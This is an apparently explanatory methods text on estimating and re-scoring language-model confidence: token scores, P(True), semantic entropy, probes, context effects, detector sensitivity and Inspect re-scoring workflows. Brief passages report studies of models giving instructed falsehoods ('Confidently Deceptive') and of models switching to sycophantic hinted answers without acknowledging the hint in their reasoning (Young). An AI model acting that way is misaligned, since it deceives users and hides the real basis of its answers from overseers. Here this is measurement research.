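P(True) concerns whether an answer is true, while the other token scores divide probability among all the ways of wording it. P(True) usually varies little when the instructions change slightly, but it can swing widely. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports an average standard deviation across instructions of 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the dataset. In one case, however, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "the anode" under ten slightly different instructions, and P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The length-normalised likelihood stayed between 0.72 and 1.00.

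### Semantic entropy

Token scores treat "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different outputs. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. The researcher samples several answers to one question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that each follows from the other. A separate language model usually makes this judgement. If group *C* contains a share *p*_C of the answers, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

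$$SE=-\sum_C p_C\ln p_C.$$

Suppose that six of ten sampled answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and would reach its maximum, ln 10 = 2.30, if all ten differed. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives a confidence score of 0.61. The score is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the model's final answer is Canberra or Sydney. Plain sample agreement would give Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.3.

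The result depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Suppose three of the six Canberra answers are a single word, two say "It's Canberra" and one is a full sentence. If the grouping model treats these as three meanings, the entropy rises to 1.50 and the confidence score falls to 0.35, although the language model gave the same ten answers.

This kind of mistake seems common. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence with the same content. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. A general-purpose sentence encoder made the opposite mistake, giving 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact.

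Hoche and colleagues then trained their own encoder on answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B, which a larger model had marked right or wrong. The encoder learned to place right answers to the same question close together and wrong ones further away. Using it in four existing methods improved the results in 120 of 126 tests. The best combination had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest method without it. Farquhar and colleagues had found little benefit from switching between existing comparison models, which Hoche and colleagues attribute to all of those models being unsuitable for the task. In a study of objections, models may vary the length of their replies more after being challenged, which could raise semantic entropy even if the answers stay the same.

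The number of samples also affects measured entropy. Entropy computed from a few samples is too low on average, by roughly (*r* − 1)/(2*n*) for *r* groups and *n* samples, a standard result that *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) restates. With three groups, the shortfall is about 0.10 for ten samples and 0.20 for five. These figures are rough because the formula assumes large samples, but a researcher who draws ten answers in one condition and five in the other could find a difference of about 0.1 even if the true entropies are equal.

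Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. As Hobelsberger and colleagues note, a model that repeats the same wrong answer looks perfectly consistent.

### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, saves a hidden state for each question from a chosen layer and token, and labels the model's answers right or wrong. The usual linear probe, which *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses, has the form

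$$\text{score}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that right answers tend to score high and wrong answers low. Suppose the hidden state were just (2, −1), with weights (0.8, 0.5) and *b* = −0.3. The weighted sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The researcher then freezes the weights and applies the probe to new questions.

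*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) trained probes on 2,000 arithmetic problems, of which the model had solved 1,600. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The researchers chose the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the problems and testing on the rest. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.93.

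A probe that reads a model's hidden states before the model answers can't base its prediction on the answer. Moreno Cencerrado and Gonzalvez Hawthorne (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on trivia questions. The probes also predicted the model's success on other kinds of factual questions, but less well on mathematics. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can succeed by recognising hard questions, and so also tests whether probes separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

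In the invented study, a probe at the last token of the original question would give a contrast of exactly 0. Most language models process text from left to right, so the objection, which comes later, can't change the hidden state at that token.

Probes that read the answer avoid this problem. *Not One Belief* (2026) trains a probe on a model's first answers, then applies the frozen probe to the same questions in later turns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. This is close to what the invented study would need, but a probe trained on first answers may not predict correctness as well after an objection. A probe may also pick up something simple, such as length, so *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares its probe with a classifier that uses only features of the text.

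Researchers can also alter hidden states to see what a signal depends on. The state at the last token before the answer directly determines the probabilities for the answer's first token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that altering this state had no effect on stated confidence, while altering the state at a position just after the answer had a substantial effect. Stated confidence is therefore probably not a simple report of the token probabilities, and the two could disagree even if researchers measured both perfectly.

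### The same answers in three contexts

A token's probability depends on the text before it, so the same answer can have different token scores in different contexts. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about how stated confidence compares with token scores. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested whether this dependence on context affects the comparison.

They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions from four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. This makes 20 settings, each with 734 to 1,155 answers. One prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. They placed the same answer after different texts and computed its length-normalised likelihood in three contexts:

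- In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the answer.
- In the Answer slot, the user's message is the question alone, and the reply starts with "Answer:".
- In the Guess slot, the user's message is the full prompt that asks for a guess and a probability, and the reply starts with "Guess:". The model originally wrote its answer here.

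For each setting, they computed the ECE and AUROC of both signals and took the gap between them:

$$g=M(\text{stated confidence})-M(\text{token score}),$$

where *M* is either statistic. The table shows how the gap changed between the bare context and the Guess slot.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the gap in the bare context | 0.304 | 0.145 |
| Average size of the change | 0.287 | 0.189 |
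| Settings where the 95% interval for the change excludes 0 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Settings where the better signal flips | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The change was therefore about as large as the gap researchers were trying to measure. A setting counts as a flip only if the gap was clearly different from 0 in both contexts. Counting less certain cases would add five flips under AUROC and none under ECE.

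The token score had a higher AUROC in the Guess slot in all 20 settings. Its average AUROC rose from 0.568, not much better than chance, to 0.757, while the average for stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Rescaling the token score would not change its AUROC, so the context must have changed how the score ranks the answers.

Under ECE, the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled. The average signed gap was 0.124 in the bare context and 0.126 in the Guess slot, so reporting only this average would have hidden the effect. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings in the bare context and above it in all 20 in the Guess slot. The higher scores improved calibration in 8 of the 10 settings where the model answered more than half the questions correctly, and in none of the other 10.

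Kim and Kang found the same pattern in four larger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. The average change in these models was 0.31 to 0.36 under ECE and 0.20 to 0.30 under AUROC. In the base versions of the five main models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the average change was smaller, about 0.14 under both statistics, and the token score's AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings.

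### Which part of the prompt matters

The Answer slot and the Guess slot differ in both the user's message and the label before the answer. To separate the effects of the two, Kim and Kang paired each of four messages with each label and scored the same answers every time. The table gives the token score's average AUROC, with the average score in brackets.

| User's message | Reply starts with "Answer:" | Reply starts with "Guess:" |
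|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 (0.185) | 0.611 (0.229) |
| Request for a short guess only | 0.722 (0.562) | 0.719 (0.582) |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 (0.608) | 0.759 (0.663) |
| Full prompt | 0.709 (0.612) | 0.757 (0.732) |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a short guess. Asking for a probability raises the scores but hardly changes the AUROC under the "Guess:" label. Asking for a short guess adds 0.173 under "Answer:" and 0.109 under "Guess:". Because the size of each effect depends on the order of the changes, Kim and Kang don't assign a fixed share to each part of the prompt.

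A likely explanation is that chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence. A one-word answer then starts with an improbable token whether it is right or wrong, so the score mostly measures how unusual the format is. Kim and Kang don't test this directly, but their multiple-choice results are consistent with it. The bare prompt in that experiment already asks for a single letter, and the context changed the ECE gap by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For Qwen3.5-9B, though, the gap changed by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two datasets.

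Part of the rise in the Guess slot also comes from how the answers were chosen. The models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, so an answer should be more probable under the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, given when the models were asked only for a short guess. In the Guess slot, the original answers scored 0.187 higher than the second set. In the bare context, which had produced neither set, the difference was 0.008.

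Scoring saved answers again can change what their probabilities measure. In the invented study, the saved probabilities come from the conversation in which the model wrote each answer. Scoring all 400 answers after the question alone would instead measure how probable each answer is when the model has seen no objection.

### The effect of other choices

Kim and Kang also varied how they combined token probabilities, how they marked answers and how they estimated ECE. The table gives the average change each choice made to the gap. Every row except the first shows the effect separately for token scores from the bare context and from the Guess slot.

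| Choice | ECE, bare | ECE, Guess | AUROC, bare | AUROC, Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Exact match instead of a looser marking rule | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| First-token instead of length-normalised score | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| Another estimator of ECE | 0.005–0.027 | 0.004–0.010 | – | – |

The context matters most and the ECE estimator least. The effect of the marking rule depends on the context. Kim and Kang tested exact match on the 15 settings without TruthfulQA, and it lowered measured accuracy by 0.106 on average. In the bare context, accuracy usually lay between the token score and the higher stated confidence. Lowering accuracy moved it closer to the token score and further from the stated confidence, so the gap between their errors could change by up to about twice 0.106. In the Guess slot, both signals were above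 accuracy, so their errors grew by nearly the same amount and the gap changed little.

With three contexts and two ways of combining token probabilities, a researcher can make the comparison in six ways. The choice among them changed which signal looked better in 9 of 20 settings under ECE and 17 of 20 under AUROC, though some of these reversals may be noise.

### Scoring the same answer

In Kim and Kang's study, the stated confidence, the token score and the correctness label must all refer to the same answer to the same question. A study breaks this rule if it takes the token score from the dataset's reference answer while the other two refer to the model's answer.

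Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own answer can make the token score look better. In the Guess slot, this lowered the average score from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answer's average score was 0.460 when the model was right and 0.105 when it was wrong. The reference is often the same string as the model's answer when the model is right, but is an answer the model didn't give when it is wrong. The score therefore contains information about correctness that is available only to someone who knows the right answer.

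In the invented study, comparing a confidence number for Sydney with a token score for Canberra would break the same rule.

Kim and Kang recommend that studies report:

- the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer;
- that the token score and correctness label use the model's own answer;
- the full text before the scored answer, including the chat formatting and where the answer starts;
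- how they combine token probabilities;
- the marking rule and answer format;
- a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE;
- the ECE estimator and its bins;
- paired confidence intervals for the gap, naming a better signal only where the intervals exclude 0 in both contexts;
- the source and exact wording of any answer that the researchers gave the model to rate.

Many papers leave some of this out. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 published comparisons and found that 11 stated the context of the token-based or sample-based score. They chose these papers by a targeted search, so the figure doesn't describe the whole field.

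They argue that no context is neutral and that researchers should choose one that matches how they will use the score. If a system uses confidence to decide whether to give its own answer, the token score should come from the prompt that produced that answer.

Their experiments cover short English answers, mostly from small open models, generated with greedy decoding and marked by string matching. They did not test closed models, long answers, reasoning before the answer or multi-turn conversations, so the size of the effect in a study of objections is unknown. They also did not correct the confidence intervals for the number of comparisons.

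*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on longer conversations. With three earlier questions and answers placed before each new question, most of the 19 methods tested separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as they did without them. Telling the model to be confident weakened the methods more, especially probability-based scores for GPT-4o mini. However, the earlier exchanges, unlike an objection, did not challenge the answer being scored.

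### Scores that barely react to the answer

Kim and Kang also asked the models to rate answers without saying who wrote them. The models' stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question. On TriviaQA, the difference was 0.074, which is less than the 0.114 gained by giving a correct answer in the dataset's main form instead of a listed alternative. When the correct answer was in the alternative form, the models rated the wrong answer slightly higher.

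Xia and colleagues found that many other detectors react just as weakly. They tested ten confidence methods on 11 models, though some methods couldn't run on GPT-4o. For each question, they sampled ten answers, had GPT-4o group them by meaning, and compared the largest group with the smallest. To measure sensitivity, they took the average difference in confidence between the two groups, subtracted the average difference within the largest group, and used the absolute value of the result.

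Suppose two answers meaning Canberra score 0.80 and 0.90, and one meaning Sydney scores 0.60. The average difference between the groups is 0.25. The average difference within the Canberra group is 0.05 rather than 0.10 because it includes each answer's comparison with itself. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.25 gives a sensitivity of 0.20.

The table separates pairs of groups that were both right or both wrong from pairs in which only one was right.

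| Method | Same correctness | Different correctness |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.231 | 0.347 |
| Probe at the answer's last token | 0.170 | 0.270 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.084 | 0.089 |
| Classifier that reads the question and answer | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| Statistic from hidden states | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.039 | 0.043 |
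| Statistic from attention | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Boosted token probability | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Probe at the question's last token | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Low scores in the second column are stronger evidence of a problem, because two wrong answers can deserve the same confidence. Seven of the ten methods still scored below 0.1 in that column. Xia and colleagues suggest that methods react more when they use information from close to the generated answer, which fits the difference between the two probes.

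Ordinary tests can miss this weakness. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave each question a random difficulty and used a score that depended only on that difficulty, not on the answer. The score still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A detector could therefore do well on a benchmark even if its score stays the same when a model in the invented study changes its answer from Canberra to Sydney.

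Sensitivity partly reflects how widely a method spreads its scores, so low sensitivity doesn't always mean that a score has lost information. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts likelihoods into better-calibrated probabilities. It reduced sensitivity from 0.200 to 0.043, but the AUROC stayed the same on every dataset because the order of the answers didn't change.

High sensitivity isn't always good either, because the measure doesn't account for whether the right or wrong answer gets the higher confidence. When asked which type of lens is thicker at its edges than in the middle, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes gave the wrong answer, "Convex", and sometimes the right one, "Concave". Its stated confidence was 1.00 for the wrong answer and 0.00 for the right one, which gave the maximum sensitivity of 1.00.

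## How to re-score saved outputs

A researcher who doubts a finding about confidence can often check it by re-scoring, which means applying a new detector to saved outputs without rerunning the studied model. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the result comes from the scoring.

Even a simple extraction rule can change the measured accuracy a lot. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used Qwen3-8B to generate one set of answers to 1,319 school maths problems, then scored the same answers with three extractors. Accuracy was 90.37% when the extractor took the last number in each answer and 87.87% when it took the number after a fixed marker. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

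### What each detector needs

Which detectors you can use depends on what the original researchers saved. The table lists the records each detector needs and the extra model calls it requires.

| Saved records | Detectors that can run | Further model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Text of each reply | Hedge word list, parser for stated confidence | None |
| Text of each reply | LLM judge, mapper from phrases to probabilities | A judge or a small helper model |
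| Text and the log-probability of each generated token | Sequence likelihood, length-normalised likelihood, first-token and lowest-token scores | None |
| Text and log-probabilities of the other answer letters | Normalised score for multiple-choice answers | None |
| Several answers per question | Sample agreement on short answers | None |
| Several answers per question | Semantic entropy | A model that groups answers by meaning |
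| Hidden states from the right layer and token | A probe that someone has already trained | None |
| Text and full prompts, plus access to the studied model | P(True), token scores in a new context, probes on recomputed hidden states | Scoring passes through the studied model |
| Prompts only | Any detector | New generation |

(A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, the form in which most software reports token probabilities.)

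Few studies save hidden states, partly because they take up so much space. At two bytes per number, a typical model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer produces about 260 kilobytes per token, while the token's text takes up only a few bytes. Saving one layer at one token needs only 8 kilobytes, but the researcher has to choose the layer and token in advance. Another reason is that a company hosting a model may give users log-probabilities but no hidden states, as *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out.

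The researchers in the invented study of objections saved the text and token probabilities of 400 answers, so they can use a word list, a parser, a mapper, a judge and several token scores. They can't compute sample agreement or semantic entropy because they have only one scored answer per question in each condition, and they can't use a probe because they have no hidden states.

### Four levels of cost

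Detectors that need no model calls are free to run and finish in seconds. They also give the same scores every time, so another researcher can reproduce the result exactly from the saved files.

**Judge calls** cost money, but they don't require rerunning the studied model. The same is true of calls to the helper models that group answers or turn phrases into probabilities. Researchers should also save the judge's outputs, because a judge may score the same reply differently on another day, and its provider may withdraw the model.

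In a **scoring pass**, the researcher gives the studied model a text, and the model returns probabilities for the text's tokens or for the next token without writing a new answer. P(True) and token scores in a new context both need scoring passes. A scoring pass can also estimate token probabilities that the original study didn't save, if the full original context survives. In the objection condition, that context includes the model's first answer and the user's reply.

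In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) re-scored answers that models had written under various instructions, some of which asked for falsehoods. To find out whether a model's low confidence in a false answer depended on the instruction, they put each saved answer in a fresh context with only the original question and computed P(True). This didn't work for GPT-OSS-20B, whose chat format didn't allow the required True/False completion.

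A fresh context would limit what P(True) could detect in the invented study. If the model answers "Canberra" both before and after an objection, and the researcher shows it only the question and the word "Canberra", the two inputs are identical, so P(True) is the same for both apart from small numerical differences, even if the objection affected the model. The contrast can therefore come only from questions where the answer changed. Including the objection in the context avoids this problem, but P(True) then measures how the model rates the answer after reading the objection.

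A scoring pass also has to read the probability at the right token. Verma scored one model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in four ways. Three gave accuracies between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, because it read the probability of the answer letter at the first position of a chat reply, where the model didn't reliably put the letter.

**New generation** is necessary if researchers want semantic entropy but saved only one answer per question, or if they want stated confidence but never asked for it. Asking a model to rate a saved answer is a borderline case, because the model generates a new rating for an old answer. Asad and colleagues did this when they asked for ratings in fresh contexts.

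Generating the answers again usually doesn't reproduce the original text if it was lost, even with greedy decoding, because small numerical differences in the software can change which token is most probable. In Verma's tests, changing only the part of the software that computes attention altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

### A study that had lost its texts

For this reason, Farmanfarmaian (2026) had to generate new answers in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*. The study tested whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, does better on competition maths problems when its prompt includes four candidate solutions. The prompt contained the problem and the solutions in one condition, the problem and only the solutions' final answers in another, and the problem alone in a third.

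The original extractor took the first valid answer in each reply. If a reply mentioned a candidate's answer of 50 but ended with 42, the extractor would record 50. Extracting the final answer instead would have tested for this error without any model calls, but Farmanfarmaian hadn't kept the replies, so the test required 1,416 new ones, one in each of the three conditions for each of 472 sets of candidates.

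Re-scoring almost eliminated one finding. When at least two candidates were correct, showing full solutions instead of just their answers raised accuracy by 0.161 under the first-answer rule but by only 0.008 under the final-answer rule. Farmanfarmaian read the replies and found 24 in the answers-only condition where the model had finished with the right answer but the original extractor had taken an earlier number.

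The study's main findings held under both scoring rules. When every candidate was wrong, seeing the candidates lowered accuracy compared with solving the problem afresh, by 0.118 under the first-answer rule and 0.159 under the final-answer rule. When at least two were correct, seeing them raised accuracy by 0.290 and 0.242, respectively.

These figures all come from the new replies. In the original run, the benefit of showing full solutions was 0.177, and nobody can now find out how the final-answer rule would have changed it. To address this, Farmanfarmaian decided before generating the new replies that, under the old rule, they had to reproduce the direction and statistical significance of the original results. They did, so the same problem probably affected the original run.

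Such losses seem to be common. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the evidence for individual questions is "routinely discarded once aggregate scores are computed". In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a shared file format for test results, with a companion file for prompts, outputs and scores. The companion file is optional, so a study can follow the format without including the outputs needed for re-scoring.

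### The procedure

The researcher first makes a read-only copy of the raw outputs and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a character. Any cleaning, such as removing line breaks or an apology, belongs in the detector. If the researcher cleans the saved file instead, nobody can later test whether the cleaning caused the result.

Each question and each reply needs a permanent identifier. Row position isn't enough, because sorting or filtering the file would pair the wrong neutral and objection answers. The mean of each condition would look normal, so the mistake would be easy to miss.

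Every change to a detector creates a new version, with its own name and scores. For a word list, the version covers the words and the matching rules. For a judge, it covers the exact model, the prompt and the settings. Verma recommends recording the extracted answer, the judgement, the scorer's version and the reason for any failure for each item. For one reply in the invented study, "I may have been unclear. The capital is Canberra. 85", the records might look like this:

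| Question | Reply | Detector | Text used | Score | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | r283 | Hedge list, version 1 | "may" | hedged | none |
| 017 | r283 | Hedge list, version 2 (apologies masked) | none | not hedged | none |
| 017 | r283 | Number parser, version 1 | "85" | 85 | none |

The extracted text makes it easy to see why the two versions of the hedge list disagree.

A reply with no readable confidence should be recorded as missing, not as a confidence of zero. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a parser that takes the last valid label in a reply and marks the reply invalid if there is none. The study reports the share of valid replies separately from accuracy, which is calculated only on valid replies. A study of objections should report this share for each condition.

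The researcher then scores the replies blind, mixing all 400 in random order, hiding their conditions and scoring them in one batch. If the researcher scored the neutral replies in March and the objection replies in April, an update to a hosted judge in between could look like an effect of the objection. Some replies will still reveal their condition, for example by beginning "I apologise for the confusion", but blinding stops file names and scoring order from influencing the result. It helps most when people label replies by hand.

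Finally, the researcher compares the detectors item by item, because the average difference between two conditions can stay nearly the same even when many individual scores change. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how well a model answered questions about a coding agent's work from the agent's reports alone and from the full record. A judge graded each answer against a reference answer. When they reworded the references for 300 questions and left the model's answers unchanged, the gap between the two conditions moved by only 0.010, but the grades changed for 18.3% of the questions in the reports-only condition and 11.7% in the full-record condition. Conclusions about particular questions might therefore have depended on the wording of the references.

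It also helps to decide in advance which detectors to run and what would count as a change in the finding. A researcher who tries enough word lists and judge prompts could probably find one that gives almost any result.

### Re-scoring a log in Inspect

Inspect, a framework for testing models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats generation and scoring as separate steps. It writes each run to a log file. As UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains, a researcher can leave out scoring when generating the answers and then apply any number of scorers, Inspect's term for detectors, to the log. For the invented study, the commands might be:

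```
inspect eval objection.py --model studied-model --no-score

inspect score logs/objection.eval \
    --scorer detectors.py@hedge_list_v1 --output-file scored.eval

inspect score scored.eval \
    --scorer detectors.py@hedge_list_v2 --action append --overwrite
```

The first command generates the replies. The second applies the word list and writes the scores to a new file, leaving the original log unchanged. The third adds the scores from the revised list to that new file. In the third command, `--action append` keeps the old scores beside the new ones, and `--overwrite` lets Inspect update the scored file instead of making another copy. Changing `--action append` to `--action overwrite` would delete the earlier scores and make an item-by-item comparison impossible.

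Researchers can also call the scoring function from Python, for instance to run the same judge prompt with four judge models and compare the results.

A re-scoring command can call the studied model by accident. According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, the command uses the model recorded in the log unless the researcher names another. If a judge doesn't specify its own model, the studied model could end up judging its own outputs. The command also runs code named in the log, so UK AISI advises using it only on logs from a trusted source.

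Inspect's log stores the input, output and scores for each question. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, if the dataset has no identifiers, Inspect numbers the questions in order by default, so the numbers no longer match across runs if someone shuffles the dataset. Inspect also keeps the raw exchange with the model's provider for only the first few calls and for errors, unless the researcher asks it to keep them all. If someone corrects a score by hand, the log can keep the old score along with the editor's name and reason.

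Some packages for measuring confidence also accept saved outputs. *UQLM* (2025), the Python package that accompanies Bouchard and Chauhan's study, can score existing responses without a connected language model. Token scores also require the saved log-probabilities, as CVS Health's *White-Box Uncertainty Quantification* explains.

### Three classifiers on 10,276 reasoning traces

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used several detectors to re-score the same large set of saved outputs. The study measures whether models acknowledge hints, not how confident they are, but a check on a confidence finding would use the same design.

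Twelve open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One type of hint, for example, was sycophantic and suggested that a professor favoured the answer. Young took the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and asked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Three classifiers gave three overall rates:

- A set of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
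- A pipeline that used the same patterns and then sent the remaining cases to three LLM judges, which decided by majority vote, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every case separately, gave 69.7%.

The pipeline keeps every case the patterns match and can only add more, so its rate can't be lower than theirs. The Sonnet judge had a stricter task. It was supposed to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, so a passing mention wasn't enough.

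The classifiers also ranked the models differently. The table gives the rates for four of the twelve models, as percentages.

| Model | Patterns | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Rank: pipeline | Rank: Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 | 2 | 1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 9 | 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 | 12 | 12 |

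OLMo-3.1-32B acknowledged hints 27.0 percentage points less often than Qwen3.5-27B when outputs were scored with the pipeline, but 12.7 points more often when they were scored with the Sonnet judge. Across all twelve models, the Spearman correlation between the pipeline and judge rankings was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

The largest disagreement was over sycophantic hints. Young gives the counts for all 2,034 of these cases:

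| | Sonnet judge: acknowledged | Sonnet judge: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| **Pipeline: acknowledged** | 1,095 | 883 |
| **Pipeline: not acknowledged** | 2 | 54 |

The classifiers agree on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 cases, so the observed agreement is *P*ₒ = 1,149/2,034 = 0.565. The pipeline finds an acknowledgement in 1,978 cases, or 97.2%, and the Sonnet judge in 1,097, or 53.9%. The agreement expected by chance is

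$$P_e=0.972\times0.539+0.028\times0.461=0.537.$$

Cohen's kappa is therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{0.565-0.537}{1-0.537}=0.06.$$

The conventional label for this kappa, "slight" agreement, is misleading here because kappa can't be high when two classifiers have such different overall rates. Even if the pipeline had accepted every case that the Sonnet judge accepted, kappa would be only 0.064, and the actual table is two cases away from that limit. The disagreement is systematic, with the Sonnet judge rejecting nearly half the cases that the pipeline accepts.

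McNemar's test checks whether two classifiers have the same acceptance rate on the same cases. It uses only the cases where they disagree, because the others add equally to both rates. If *b* is the number of cases that only the pipeline accepts and *c* is the number that only the Sonnet judge accepts, the difference between the two rates is (*b* − *c*)/2,034 = 43.3 percentage points.

If the true rates were equal, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Then *b* would average (*b* + *c*)/2, with a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*)/2. Measuring how many standard deviations *b* is from its average gives

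$$z=\frac{b-(b+c)/2}{\sqrt{b+c}/2}=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and squaring this gives McNemar's statistic:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(883-2)^2}{885}=877.0.$$

Values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. The test assumes the cases are independent, which isn't quite right because the same questions recur across models, but a split of 883 to 2 leaves little doubt that the rates differ.

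Two classifiers can give similar overall rates and still disagree on many individual cases. For hints that revealed what an automatic grader expected, the pipeline and the Sonnet judge gave rates of 80.6% and 77.7%, but they disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases (19%). The disagreements went 313 one way and 230 the other, so most of them cancelled out in the overall rates.

Young has no human labels, so the study can't establish which classifier is most accurate. The pattern matcher's breakdown by hint type is probably wrong. Its rates for the five types average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases, but its overall rate is 74.4%. The twelve rates for individual models are consistent with the overall rate.

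### Re-scoring the invented study

The same methods work for the claim that confidence falls after an objection. The researchers run a word list, a parser and a token score on the 400 saved replies, and none of the three methods needs a model call. The word list marks a reply as hedged if the reply contains at least one hedge. The token score is the length-normalised likelihood of the answer in its original context, and it covers the same answer as the stated confidence. For simplicity, suppose the parser can read a number in every reply.

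They also ask an LLM judge to score decisiveness, which takes 400 calls. Young paid $48.99 for the Sonnet judge on 10,276 cases, so 400 calls at that price would cost about $2.

| Detector | Neutral | After objection | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list: replies hedged | 22% | 41% | +19 points | 12 to 26 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 88 | 80 | −8 | −11 to −5 |
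| Token score, 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | +0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Judge's decisiveness score, 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.02 | −0.05 to 0.01 |

The word list and the stated numbers both suggest lower confidence after an objection, while the token score suggests slightly higher confidence. The judge's result is unclear because its interval includes both zero and a fall of up to 0.05, so it doesn't show that decisiveness stayed the same.

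Each interval accounts for the pairing of replies. For the three numerical scores, the researchers subtract the neutral score from the objection score for each question. If *s* is the standard deviation of these 200 differences, the interval is the mean difference plus or minus 1.96*s*/√200. For stated confidence, *s* is about 22, which gives −8 ± 3.

For the word list, the researchers count how many questions changed from one condition to the other:

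| | After objection: hedged | After objection: not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral: hedged** | 32 | 12 |
| **Neutral: not hedged** | 50 | 106 |

The model hedged on 50 questions only after the objection and on 12 only in the neutral condition. The difference is 38 out of 200, or 19 points. McNemar's test works here too, although the comparison is now between two conditions with one detector instead of between two detectors. Its statistic is 38²/62 = 23.3. With *b* = 50, *c* = 12 and *n* = 200, the interval is

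$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=0.19\pm0.07.$$

The researchers then read the 50 newly hedged replies. Many contain sentences such as "I'm sorry, I may have been unclear", where the hedge is unrelated to the answer. The researchers write a second version of the detector that deletes any sentence apologising for the earlier reply before it looks for hedges, and they apply it to both conditions.

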